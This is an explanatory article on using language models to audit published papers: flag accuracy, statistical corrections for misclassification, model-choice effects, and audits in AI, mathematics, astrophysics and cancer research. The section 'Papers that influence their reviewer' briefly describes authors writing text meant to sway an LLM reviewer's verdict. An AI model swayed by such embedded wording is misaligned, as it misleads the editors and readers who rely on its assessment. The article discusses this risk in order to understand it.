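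The entries in an answer key can also be wrong. When people checked 118 of the errors that Xi and colleagues had planted, they judged that eight weren't valid errors, and a model that correctly ignored one of those would have lost a point. If an expert made a mistake in the reference solution to a physics problem, graders would mark a correct answer wrong until somebody redid the calculation. Experts can settle a dispute over a calculation because it has a definite answer, but many criticisms of a paper's method have no such answer, and two competent reviewers may never agree on whether a control group was adequate.

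Authors are well placed to judge flags on their own papers, though not impartial. When Google offered PAT to authors submitting to two computer science conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other found its feedback mostly or entirely factual, while over 90% at both found it very or mostly helpful. The helpfulness ratings may be higher because a few good catches make up for several bad ones. That trade-off may suit an author with one paper better than someone checking flags on ten thousand. Users of the public version of OpenAIReview gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike, and Nguyen and colleagues report that most complaints were about false positives and trivial points.

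There is also indirect evidence that the comments aren't just noise. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview on conference papers that ranked high or low on measures such as citations and reviewers' scores. With GPT-5.5, it made an average of 22 comments on the weaker papers and still made 16 on the stronger ones. In 83% of pairs, the weaker paper received more comments than the stronger one.

### Papers that influence their reviewer

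In all these tests, the papers' authors had no reason to deceive a model, but that may change. A language model receives the paper and its instructions as one stream of text, so wording in the paper can sway its verdict as well as inform it. Xi and colleagues cite research from 2024 which found that authors could easily manipulate reviews written by language models, and that the models favoured papers by well-known authors. King and Worthington include manipulation among the known risks of automated review, even though they rate the reviews highly. By July 2026, the general science press was covering the problem (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*).

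Zubeldia and colleagues also suggest that authors may learn which kinds of error a popular system tends to miss. If everyone uses the same few models, a weakness in one of them affects a large part of the literature at once. In full-corpus reading, the danger is greatest with recent papers, whose authors may have expected a model to read them. Papers from before about 2023 are much safer in this respect.

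A paper can also mislead a model without being manipulative. One of the retracted mathematics papers from SPOT stated a false property of certain maps between infinite-dimensional spaces. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the claim when it read the paper in a single call, but PAT, running on the same model, constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

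## What do reading errors do to a corpus-wide count?

A model will misread some papers in any large corpus, and the mistakes don't cancel out when someone adds up the answers. Suppose that 6% of a corpus of 100,000 papers contain a certain statistical error, and that a model detects it with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The model flags 5,400 of the 6,000 papers with the error and 4,700 of the 94,000 without it, or 10,100 in all. The apparent rate is 10.1% instead of the true 6%, and only 53% of the flagged papers contain the error.

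A larger corpus reduces random error, which comes from the luck of which papers end up in the collection. Systematic error comes from how the model reads, and it stays the same size. With 1,000 papers, the 95% margin around the apparent rate is about 1.9 percentage points either way, which gives an interval of 8.2% to 12.0%. With 100,000 papers, the margin is only 0.2 points, and the interval is 9.9% to 10.3%. Both intervals exclude the true figure, so the narrower one makes the larger study look more trustworthy even though its count is no closer to the truth.

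In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) adds that results vary with prompt wording and model choice. Standard confidence intervals don't account for that variation, so they miss the true value more often as the data grow.

Reading errors distort counts of rare features the most. If only 0.1% of the papers contained the error, the same model would flag 90 of the 100 faulty papers and 4,995 sound ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged papers would be faulty, and the apparent rate would be 5.1%, about fifty times the true rate. When a feature is rare, the false positive rate matters far more than recall, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation.

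Better recall can make a raw count less accurate. At 6% prevalence, raising recall from 90% to 95% would move the apparent rate from 10.1% to 10.4%, because the missed papers had been offsetting some of the false positives. Halving the false positive rate instead would lower the apparent rate to 7.8%. This model would overcount rare features but undercount any feature present in more than a third of the papers.

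### Working back from the error rates

If researchers know how often the model errs, they can work backwards to the true prevalence. The method is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two authors who published it in 1978 for medical tests. It uses specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, or 95% here. The flags are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

apparent rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

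In the example, that is 0.90 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.101. Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

apparent rate = prevalence × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore:

prevalence = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the example's numbers, the result is (0.101 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.051 / 0.85 = 0.06, the true 6%.

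The formula cannot give an estimate if the model flags faulty and sound papers equally often. According to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the denominator is then zero because the flags carry no information about prevalence. When the denominator is close to zero, the estimate becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

A more common problem is that nobody knows the error rates exactly. Suppose that experts identify 100 sound papers and the model flags five of them. The model's false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. With an apparent rate of 10.1% and a recall of 90%, the estimated prevalence is 9.6% at the low end of that range and negative at the high end. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate is negative whenever the apparent rate is below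 the false positive rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to handle that uncertainty. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, and measured the model's accuracy on 164 pairs. It then corrected the totals for 65,704 pairs, setting any negative estimate to zero. To calculate intervals for the corrected totals, it repeated the correction 10,000 times, randomly varying both the papers and the error rates. This method still assumes the model is equally accurate across all the pairs.

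The error rates also have to come from the same kind of reading as the count. Recall on planted errors is usually unsuitable, partly because researchers often measure it per error when they want to count papers. A model that finds each error 60% of the time would flag 94% of papers with three errors, if its misses were independent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) had a similar mismatch in a study of AI agents that handle transactions, and could use the correction only to suggest the order of magnitude. In one batch the model flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a true rate from a count of zero.

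### Correcting the average directly

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't need separate estimates of recall and specificity. Experts label a random sample of the papers, and researchers compare their answers with the model's:

estimate = model's average over the corpus + average of (human answer − model answer) over the labelled sample

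Suppose experts label 1,000 papers and find the error in 60, while the model flags 101 of the same papers. The experts' rate is 4.1 percentage points lower than the model's, so the estimate is 10.1% − 4.1% = 6.0%.

The corrected estimate improves on the labels alone when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the sample contains 68 faulty papers, the labels alone give an estimate of 6.8%. But the model will probably flag more papers in that sample too, perhaps 108, which makes the difference −4.0 points and the corrected estimate 6.1%.

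How much this helps depends on how often the model and the experts disagree. For an estimate from the labels alone, the variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 = 0.0000564. This gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way.

Most of the corrected estimate's variance comes from the human-minus-model difference, which is −1 for a false alarm (4.7% of papers), +1 for a miss (0.6%) and 0 otherwise. Its square averages 0.053, and subtracting the square of its mean, 0.041², leaves a variance of 0.0513. Dividing by 1,000 labels gives 0.0000513. The model's average over the other 99,000 papers adds 0.101 × 0.899 / 99,000, or 0.0000009, for a total of 0.0000522.

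The ratio of 0.0000564 to 0.0000522 is 1.08, so reading the whole corpus improved the estimate's precision about as much as labelling 80 more papers would have. If the false positive rate fell to 1%, the variance would drop to 0.0000160, and the 1,000 labels combined with the corpus reading would give about the same precision as 3,500 labels alone.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for several corrections. The table shows the margins these formulas give for this example, in percentage points.

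| Method, with 1,000 expert labels | Margin at 5% false positives | Worth this many labels | Margin at 1% false positives | Worth this many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±1.5 | 1,000 | ±1.5 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.6 | 800 | ±0.9 | 2,900 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 | 1,080 | ±0.8 | 3,500 |
| Tuned version | ±1.1 | 1,800 | ±0.7 | 3,900 |

A team using the weaker reader and the Rogan–Gladen correction would do better to ignore the model and report the experts' 6%. Estimating both error rates from the 1,000 labels adds more uncertainty than the 99,000 extra papers remove.

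The tuned version multiplies the model's answers by a weight before using them. Here the best weight is about 0.52, so a flag counts as roughly half a case. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the labels alone. The gain is small for very rare features. At 0.1% prevalence and 5% false positives, even the best weight would improve precision only as much as about 15 extra labels would.

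Rereading flagged papers with a model could be a better use of money than hand-labelling more papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that hand-coding costs roughly €150 a paper, so 1,000 labels would cost €150,000, although a single yes-or-no question should take less time than their full codebook. Rereading all 10,100 flagged papers with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $4,200, at the earlier estimate of about 41 cents a paper. If that removed four in five false alarms without losing real cases, it would improve the count about as much as 2,400 additional labels.

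### How constant prevalence can look like a trend

In many corpus studies, whether a rate is rising matters more than its exact value. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same over time, a raw count shows the right direction but understates the change. With 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, a real rise from 6% to 10% would appear as a rise from 10.1% to 13.5%, or 3.4 percentage points instead of 4.

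If the model's error rates change over time, they can create a false trend. Suppose the true rate stays at 6%, but recent papers are 50% longer than older ones, which gives the model more chances to flag an error that isn't there. The false positive rate might then rise from 5% to 7.4%, which would raise the apparent rate from 10.1% to 12.4%. With 50,000 papers in each period, that increase is more than eleven times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant. Poor scans of old papers, or a change in the terms a field uses, could have the same effect.

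Correcting both periods with the same error rates would increase the false rise from 2.3 points to 2.7. With the old rate of 5%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 6.0% for the earlier papers and 8.7% for the recent ones.

Researchers can avoid this by labelling a random sample from each period and correcting each period's estimate separately, but that takes many labels. With 500 labels per period, the labels alone leave a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points either way in the estimated change in prevalence, which is larger than many of the trends that audits report.

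Changing the model partway through a project can have the same effect. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) finds that models err in different directions on social-science labelling tasks, so a switch could reverse a conclusion even if the analysis stays the same. If a provider has retired the old model by the time a team adds a new year of papers, the team should therefore reread at least some of the earlier papers with the new model.

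### Why high accuracy doesn't protect a regression

A regression estimates how an outcome, such as whether a paper contains an error, varies with characteristics such as the paper's field or its authors' country. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a short proof that a model's reading errors can distort this estimate even when they average zero. If a model scores one group of papers too high and an equally large group too low by the same amount, the overall average is right, but the estimated gap between the groups is wrong by twice that amount.

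In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records and three annotators that labelled whether each patient had a bad reaction to a new drug. The least accurate annotator's labels gave the estimate closest to the drug's true effect, which was 1.0 on the regression's scale. That annotator was 85% accurate and made its mistakes at random, and its labels gave an effect of 0.62. The other two were both 94% accurate, but one missed more reactions among treated patients and gave 0.37, while the other missed more among untreated patients and gave 1.43.

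They also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. One study was a trial of a reading programme for 5,494 children, where human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44. The models' scores all gave positive and significant effects, but these ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The other study asked whether Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more often than it blamed them for bad news. The original study found that it did, but two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

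Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extended the idea of a labelled correction to regressions. In their method, design-based supervised learning, a statistical model first predicts the expert's answer for each paper from the language model's answer and other information. In the running example, it would give a flagged paper a value of 0.53, because 53% of flags are right. For papers that experts have labelled, researchers then add a correction:

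corrected value = prediction + (expert answer − prediction) / chance of selection

If experts label 1,000 of the 100,000 papers, each paper has a 0.01 chance of selection. A flagged paper that the experts find sound gets a corrected value of 0.53 + (0 − 0.53) / 0.01, or about −52.5. That value is meaningless for a single paper, but each labeled paper stands in for 100, and the errors cancel out on average. Researchers then run the regression on the corrected values. Even badly biased predictions don't bias the result, as long as every paper's chance of selection is known and above zero.

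In Egami and colleagues' simulation, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the truth only 40% of the time. They also tested a method that uses expert labels to correct the model's count on 18 real datasets. In one, a model labelled 500 texts as misinformation or not, with 78% accuracy. The uncorrected count was off by nine percentage points, and its interval almost never included the true value. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its interval contained the truth 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, an improvement that would otherwise take about a third more expert labels. On tasks where the model was much less accurate, the correction was barely better than using the expert labels alone.

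The method covers regressions in which the model's label is the outcome. When the label is an explanatory variable, researchers need a different correction. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers one that uses three or more imperfect annotators and no expert labels. The worry is that language models often make the same mistakes, and three models that share an error could easily all look correct.

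### Choosing the model that gives the answer

Different models make different errors, so a researcher can change a conclusion by changing the model or the prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for any such change, deliberate or not. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, the best of which was GPT-4o, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels gave a different result from the human labels on whether the difference was significant or on its direction.

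With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses without a significant difference appeared to have one. Among those with a real difference, the difference disappeared in 32% of cases and reversed in 4%. Averaging the two groups gives an overall error rate of 31%, compared with 50% for the smallest models. Higher accuracy reduced the risk, but on one task, labels with an F1 score of 96 still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

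Someone who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. At least one combination hid the difference in 98.1% of the cases where it was real, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models to choose from, a false difference was possible in 69.7% of cases.

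Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion in the study even though the estimate has barely changed, and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. In addition, about half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, which isn't how most researchers choose a question. But false results also appeared far from the threshold, so borderline cases can't explain all of them.

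Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positives at 30% to 38%. One statistical correction brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrected analyses missed many more real differences. The lowest average error rate, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no model.

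That last result seems to conflict with the theory that a well-tuned correction should do no worse than the labels alone, but the theory applies to large samples, and the correction has to be tuned on the same few labels. The datasets also contained at most about 10,000 texts, so 1,000 labels covered at least a tenth of each. In a corpus of two million papers, 1,000 labels would cover one paper in two thousand and would miss many small differences that the full corpus could reveal.

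To limit researchers' freedom to choose among models and prompts, *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends registering every model and prompt in advance and reporting all the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and proposes that researchers register their analysis, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so that they can't tune a prompt on that model beforehand. This prevents them from picking a favourable answer, but the new model's errors may still distort the result. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed a published text study with many methods and also found that switching models could change the estimates. An older, simpler classifier did about as well as several of the newer methods.

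### The labelled papers have to be random, and the labels right

Every correction that uses expert labels depends on which papers the experts read. Suppose they label only open-access papers, and the model's false positive rate is 3% on those but 5% overall. Prediction-powered inference would then subtract too little and give 7.9% instead of 6%, however many open-access papers the experts labelled. Angelopoulos and colleagues also require the model's predictions to be independent of the labelled data, so the papers used to adjust the prompt can't also be used for the correction.

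For a rare feature, experts can read a larger share of the flagged papers than of the unflagged ones, as Castro-Torres and colleagues' coders did, if researchers weight the results to correct for this. But the experts still need to read some unflagged papers. At 0.1% prevalence the model leaves 94,915 papers unflagged, and if experts read 500 of those and find no errors, there could still be around 570 missed cases, compared with the 90 the model found.

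The corrections also assume that the experts' answers are correct. If the experts find every real error but also report errors in 2% of sound papers, the corrected estimate will approach 7.9%. A larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this bias.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, object to treating human labels this way. They used 13 models, up to GPT-5.5, to repeat labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. On the half of the tasks where people agreed most, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between models and people was between 0.47 and 0.64 for all but the oldest model. Models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided people. For one study, a clearer codebook raised agreement between people from 0.27 to 0.64.

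This weakens the case for calling every mismatch a model error, but it doesn't refute the findings on regressions. Two annotators can match human labels equally often and still make their mistakes in different groups, as in Yang and Wang's simulation. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but many of their tasks had only one annotator per text, so some ambiguous texts probably remained.

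For papers without a clear answer, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. Assuming the other labels are right, researchers count every ambiguous paper first as a "no" and then as a "yes". Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 papers are ambiguous, and 2,000 of those are among the 6,000 counted as faulty. The prevalence is then between 4% and 7%. The method uses disagreement between models to estimate which papers are ambiguous, then corrects that estimate with a random sample that people have checked, so experts don't have to judge every paper.

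## What have audits of published papers found, and did the findings hold up?

Since late 2025, several groups have run models over large numbers of published papers and reported how many errors they found. The rates range from major errors in 1.5% of recent mathematics papers to at least one mistake in 99% of AI papers. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each audit counted as an error. The quality of the checking also differs. The two best-documented audits measured their accuracy on papers with human labels, but neither drew those papers at random from its whole corpus, as prediction-powered inference requires.

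### Nearly five mistakes per AI paper

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) checked 2,500 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and from the journal TMLR. They counted only what they call objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text. GPT-5 first listed the possible mistakes in each paper. In a second call, it removed those that looked like false alarms and marked any mistake that could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The process cost less than 50 cents a paper.

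The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. Just over half of the reported mistakes were mathematical. About 27% of the papers had at least one mistake that the checker classified as potentially substantive.

These mistakes vary widely in importance. One robotics paper gives 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. A paper on optimal control relies on a ratio of probabilities that doesn't exist in the case the paper describes, which invalidates three of its four main theoretical results. Another paper includes a theorem that a certain kind of neural network never gives two different graphs the same output. The human reviewer showed that the theorem is false as stated by constructing two different graphs with the same output.

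To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). All 60 papers came from the 27% with a potentially substantive mistake, so the figure may not hold for flags in the other 73%. The researchers also judged the flags themselves, and because the checker had already described each mistake, they may have accepted some descriptions that were plausible but wrong.

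The 83% is also hard to reconcile with Zubeldia and colleagues' finding that 67% of the stronger systems' mathematical flags on machine learning papers failed their checks. If the same share failed here, where 54% of the flags were mathematical, overall precision could be at most 64%. The second GPT-5 call, which was meant to remove false alarms, may explain the difference. Zubeldia and colleagues also used software to check mathematical flags, and it may have rejected some correct ones.

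Many of the false alarms came from converting the PDF to text. In one paper, the conversion lost a square root sign, which turned a correct convergence rate of 1/√n into 1/n, and the checker reported a mathematical error. In another, the checker misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. It also flagged a paper's use of the letter Z for a probability vector, although the paper had defined it.

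If 83% of the flags were right across the whole corpus, the checker would have found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. But it found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues planted in copies of five of their own papers. Dividing 3.9 by 0.6 gives 6.5 mistakes per paper, although planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The general finding that a typical AI paper contains several small mistakes seems solid, because even if only half of the flags were right, there would be more than two per paper.

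The 27% figure for substantive mistakes is less certain. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked by both. Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about the exact counts because the reviewers also disagreed with one another about which mistakes were substantive.

The study's abstract reports that the checker correctly fixed 75.8% of the mistakes it identified, which is an overstatement. The checker was given 240 confirmed mistakes and proposed fixes for 207, of which 157 were correct. The 75.8% leaves out the mistakes for which it proposed no fix. The success rate over all 240 is 65%.

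### Are newer AI papers worse?

The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. At ICLR, it rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025.

Longer papers have more room for mistakes, and recent NeurIPS files include appendices that many older ones lack, because the conference began requiring them in the main PDF only in 2024–2025. To test whether this explains the increase in mistakes, Bianchi and colleagues reran the checker on only the first 10 pages of each NeurIPS paper, the limit for the main text. The average number of mistakes still rose, and so did the share of papers with a potentially substantive one. Extra appendices therefore can't account for the whole increase at NeurIPS. Longer appendices could still explain much of the rise at ICLR, which the test didn't cover.

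Even at NeurIPS, the result doesn't mean that authors have become more careless, because newer papers may fit more equations and experiments into the same ten pages. If so, the number of mistakes per equation could have stayed the same.

The checker may also raise more false alarms on newer papers. It had no search tool, so it sometimes relied on information from GPT-5's training. This helped it catch an error in a 2018 paper, which gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. But if a 2025 paper used a dataset released after GPT-5's training, the checker might mark correct details as wrong. False alarms alone could explain the NeurIPS trend only if precision fell from 83% for the 2021 papers to about 54% for the 2025 papers. That would be a large drop, so at least part of the rise is probably real. The published precision figure can't rule out such a drop, though,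 because it pools all the years.

### Errors in mathematics, with and without a counterexample

Mathematics seems well suited to this kind of audit, because a theorem is either true or false. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) describes an automated system that processed more than 37,000 mathematics papers from arXiv, wrote a referee report on each and recommended a level of journal. The system reported 2,271 errors in 23,761 papers on numerical analysis (9.6%), 862 errors in 13,209 papers on geometric topology (6.5%), and none in 93 papers on category theory.

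The abstract presents these as error rates but mentions no expert check of even a sample, and arXiv lists the submission at 7 kilobytes, which suggests a paper of only a few pages. The 9.6% is therefore best read as the rate at which the system flagged errors. A system that wrongly flagged one sound paper in ten would produce about the same figure from a literature with no errors. It's also unclear whether the 2,271 errors come from 2,271 different papers, since one paper can contain several.

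Rivin suggests that category theory is easier for automated analysis. But a system that finds no errors in a field may be bad at finding them there, and finding none in 93 papers is compatible with a true flag rate of almost 4%. The system also reported errors in works by Leonhard Euler (d. 1783) and Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet (d. 1859). arXiv presumably holds these as modern translations or transcriptions, so a translator could have introduced some of the errors.

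Giving a counterexample is a more convincing way to report a false theorem. If a paper claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, anyone can check, without reading the proof, that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics, used GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for counterexamples to them. The team then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich who co-authored the study, summarises it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), but doesn't specify whether people or models did the verifying.

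| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear but the literal wording fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

In the older group of 656 papers, the model found some kind of counterexample in 64%, but only 39 papers, or 5.9% (95% interval 4.3% to 8.0%), had a major error. If the verification was sound, a central result in each of those 39 papers was false as stated.

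The method can also undercount errors. If a theorem is true but its proof is wrong, there is no counterexample to find, and the model may miss counterexamples that do exist. It can also overcount errors. If the model extracts a theorem but leaves out a condition stated ten pages earlier, it may refute something the paper never claimed. Omitted conditions are among the first things a verifier should look for.

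### Two papers out of 137

The fall from 5.95% to 1.46% is uncertain because the lower rate is based on only two papers out of 137. Its 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 5.2%, which slightly overlaps the interval for the older papers. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, a difference this large would have appeared about 3% of the time.

The evidence for a fall in counterexamples of all types is much stronger. The share of papers without any counterexample rose by 25 percentage points, plus or minus about nine. The rise reflects a change either in the papers or in how well the model could read them.

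Proofs and Prompts offers two explanations. Gehrunger considers it likely that some authors had already checked their papers with AI and fixed the mistakes it found. The other explanation is that more of the newer papers were partly written by AI, and models may be worse at spotting mistakes in arguments that a model produced. Mathematics papers have improved if the first explanation is right, but they may be as faulty as before if the second is.

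The pattern in the table fits the first explanation quite well. Major errors fell by three-quarters, minor errors by about half and edge cases by about a fifth, as one would expect if authors fixed the serious problems and ignored quibbles about wording. But each paper appears in only one row, presumably the one for its worst problem, so a paper could also move down to "edge case" because the model overlooked its major error. The second explanation could therefore produce a similar pattern.

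If every paper with AI involvement came out clean and all the others were just like the older papers, about 39% of the newer papers would need AI involvement to produce the observed fall. But over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in those two months. Either many authors used AI without mentioning it, which is plausible, or something else also changed, such as the mix of subjects in the sample.

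The two explanations also overlap. An author who checks a draft with GPT-6.1 Sol will remove the errors it can find, so an auditor who later reads the paper with the same model will find very little, however many errors remain. The more authors check their papers before posting, the weaker a low error rate in this kind of audit is as evidence about the errors that models can't detect. Planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written proofs would test the second explanation directly.

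For now, the rate of about 6% is a useful rough estimate for papers posted before August 2026. The 1.46% figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate, although it's reasonable to believe that the rate of detectable errors has fallen.

### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026 the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced the results of using Claude Opus 5.5 to audit astrophysics papers. He wrote on X that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and found "nearly 1000 major errors", most of them still uncorrected. The accompanying website listed 872.

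*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), by Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, examined the claims. The 50,000 figure described a shallow screening, in which the model checked 50,269 papers for signs such as text shared with other papers, leftover chatbot phrases, retractions and forgotten "TODO" notes, and found very little wrong. The 872 errors came from a close reading of 659 papers, made up of the 200 most cited and 459 from a later pass.

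In the close reading, the model listed an average of 1.3 major errors per paper. A reader of the original post could easily get a much lower rate, less than one per 50 papers, by dividing 872 by 50,000. Neither figure describes astrophysics as a whole, because the screening wasn't designed to find scientific errors and the close reading covered the most-cited papers, which aren't typical. Highly cited papers also attract follow-up studies that dispute or refine their conclusions, which gives a model more disagreements to list as errors.

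Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few entries about papers Torrey already knew. The first entry was about a 2015 paper on the relation between a galaxy's mass and its metallicity (its content of elements heavier than helium). The paper reported that its simulations matched observations of how this relation changed over cosmic time. Astronomers infer metallicity from a galaxy's light using one of several calibrations, which give different answers. According to the entry, the match depended on using different calibrations for different periods.

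Torrey thought that "simulations match observations" was perhaps generous but not an error, because the paper had evidence for it. Torrey found the audit's proposed correction barely readable and thought it put too much weight on a single calibration, which the field generally avoids because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey had co-written one of the studies that criticise the paper's claim, but astronomers can dispute a conclusion for years without anyone having made a mistake.

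Durrett's reply also implies that the website had rated this first error as only moderate, which sits oddly with a headline about major errors.

The fourth entry, which Durrett also discusses, is a different kind of accusation. It concerns a 2018 paper on how to represent supernovae in galaxy simulations, where one step allegedly breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims. Whether a method conserves momentum is a matter of algebra, so specialists should be able to settle this much more easily than whether a match with observations is good enough.

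Torrey's reading is good evidence against the entry on the 2015 paper, but it can't tell us how many of the 872 entries are wrong, because Torrey looked at only a few papers and chose familiar ones. Even if three entries drawn at random all turned out to be wrong, the true share of wrong entries could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. Durrett may well be right, more broadly, that "a lot" of the errors are the AI's own, but we can't tell how many from these examples.

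It would be just as premature to dismiss the audit's findings. Opus 5.5 found nearly all the planted errors in Rust's test on clinical trials, so it probably found some real errors in the 659 astrophysics papers. But the planted errors came from a fixed list of 14 known types, and Handmer's audit had no list of known errors to check its results against. The 872 entries are flags, which need the same confirmation as any others before anyone can count them as errors. In the cases Durrett describes, the audit used up experts' time instead of saving it.

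### A quarter of a million suspicious cancer papers

The largest of these audits looked for fraud rather than mistakes. Paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts, often with invented data, to researchers who need publications. They seem to work from templates, changing the name of the gene, drug or disease. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) searched 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024 for traces of those templates. Its model flagged 261,245 papers, or 9.9%.

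They used BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. Unlike GPT-5 or Claude, BERT can't follow a codebook or explain an answer. It learns to score texts from labelled examples. The team trained it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products, and 2,202 papers that the team presumed to be genuine. They split each abstract into sentences and gave every sentence its paper's label. The model scores a new paper by scoring each sentence and averaging the results.

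In tests on papers not used in training, the model recognised 87% of paper-mill papers. It wrongly flagged 12 of 275 presumed genuine papers (4.4%) in one test and 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) in the other. When the Rogan–Gladen correction is applied to the corpus of 2.6 million papers, the first rate implies that 6.7% are paper-mill papers and about 41% of flags are false, while the second implies 10.4% and 8%. The published 95% interval, 9.83% to 9.90%, does not account for this uncertainty. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of flags would be false if the true share were 10%.

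Both tests may also have been too easy. For its set of presumed genuine papers, the team chose ones unlikely to come from paper mills, mostly from elite journals such as *Cell* and from Sweden, Finland, Norway and Taiwan. This made sense for training because a random sample would have included undetected fakes. But a model that can tell a paper-mill abstract from one in *Cell* may still wrongly flag an honest, formulaic abstract from a less prestigious journal.

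The problem is most serious for Chinese papers. Chinese institutions account for 68% of flagged papers, and the model flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers, compared with 2% of American ones. Only 101 of the 2,202 genuine examples in the training set came from China, all from four prestigious journals. The model could therefore have learned to associate ordinary features of Chinese scientific writing with fraud.

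Scancar and colleagues recognise this risk but take the model's mistakes as a sign that it doesn't flag Chinese papers too readily. Chinese papers made up 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. However, about half of the test papers were presumed genuine, and few of those can have been Chinese, so roughly nine in ten of the paper-mill papers must have been Chinese. The model therefore missed Chinese paper-mill papers about as often as others. That doesn't show how often it flags genuine Chinese papers, and the tests contained too few of those to find out.

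Other evidence suggests that the model detects something real. It flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found problems such as misidentified cell lines or wrong genetic sequences, although it had no information about those problems. It also flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before the first reports of paper mills. If most flags were false alarms caused by general features of scientific writing, we would expect more of them in that period. But the topics and origins of cancer research have changed since then, so the false positive rate may have risen.

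The share of each year's papers that the model flagged rose from 1% to more than 15% by the early 2020s. Such a large rise is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Most of the retracted papers used to train the model came from 2013 to 2023, so it may have missed older fakes that followed different templates.

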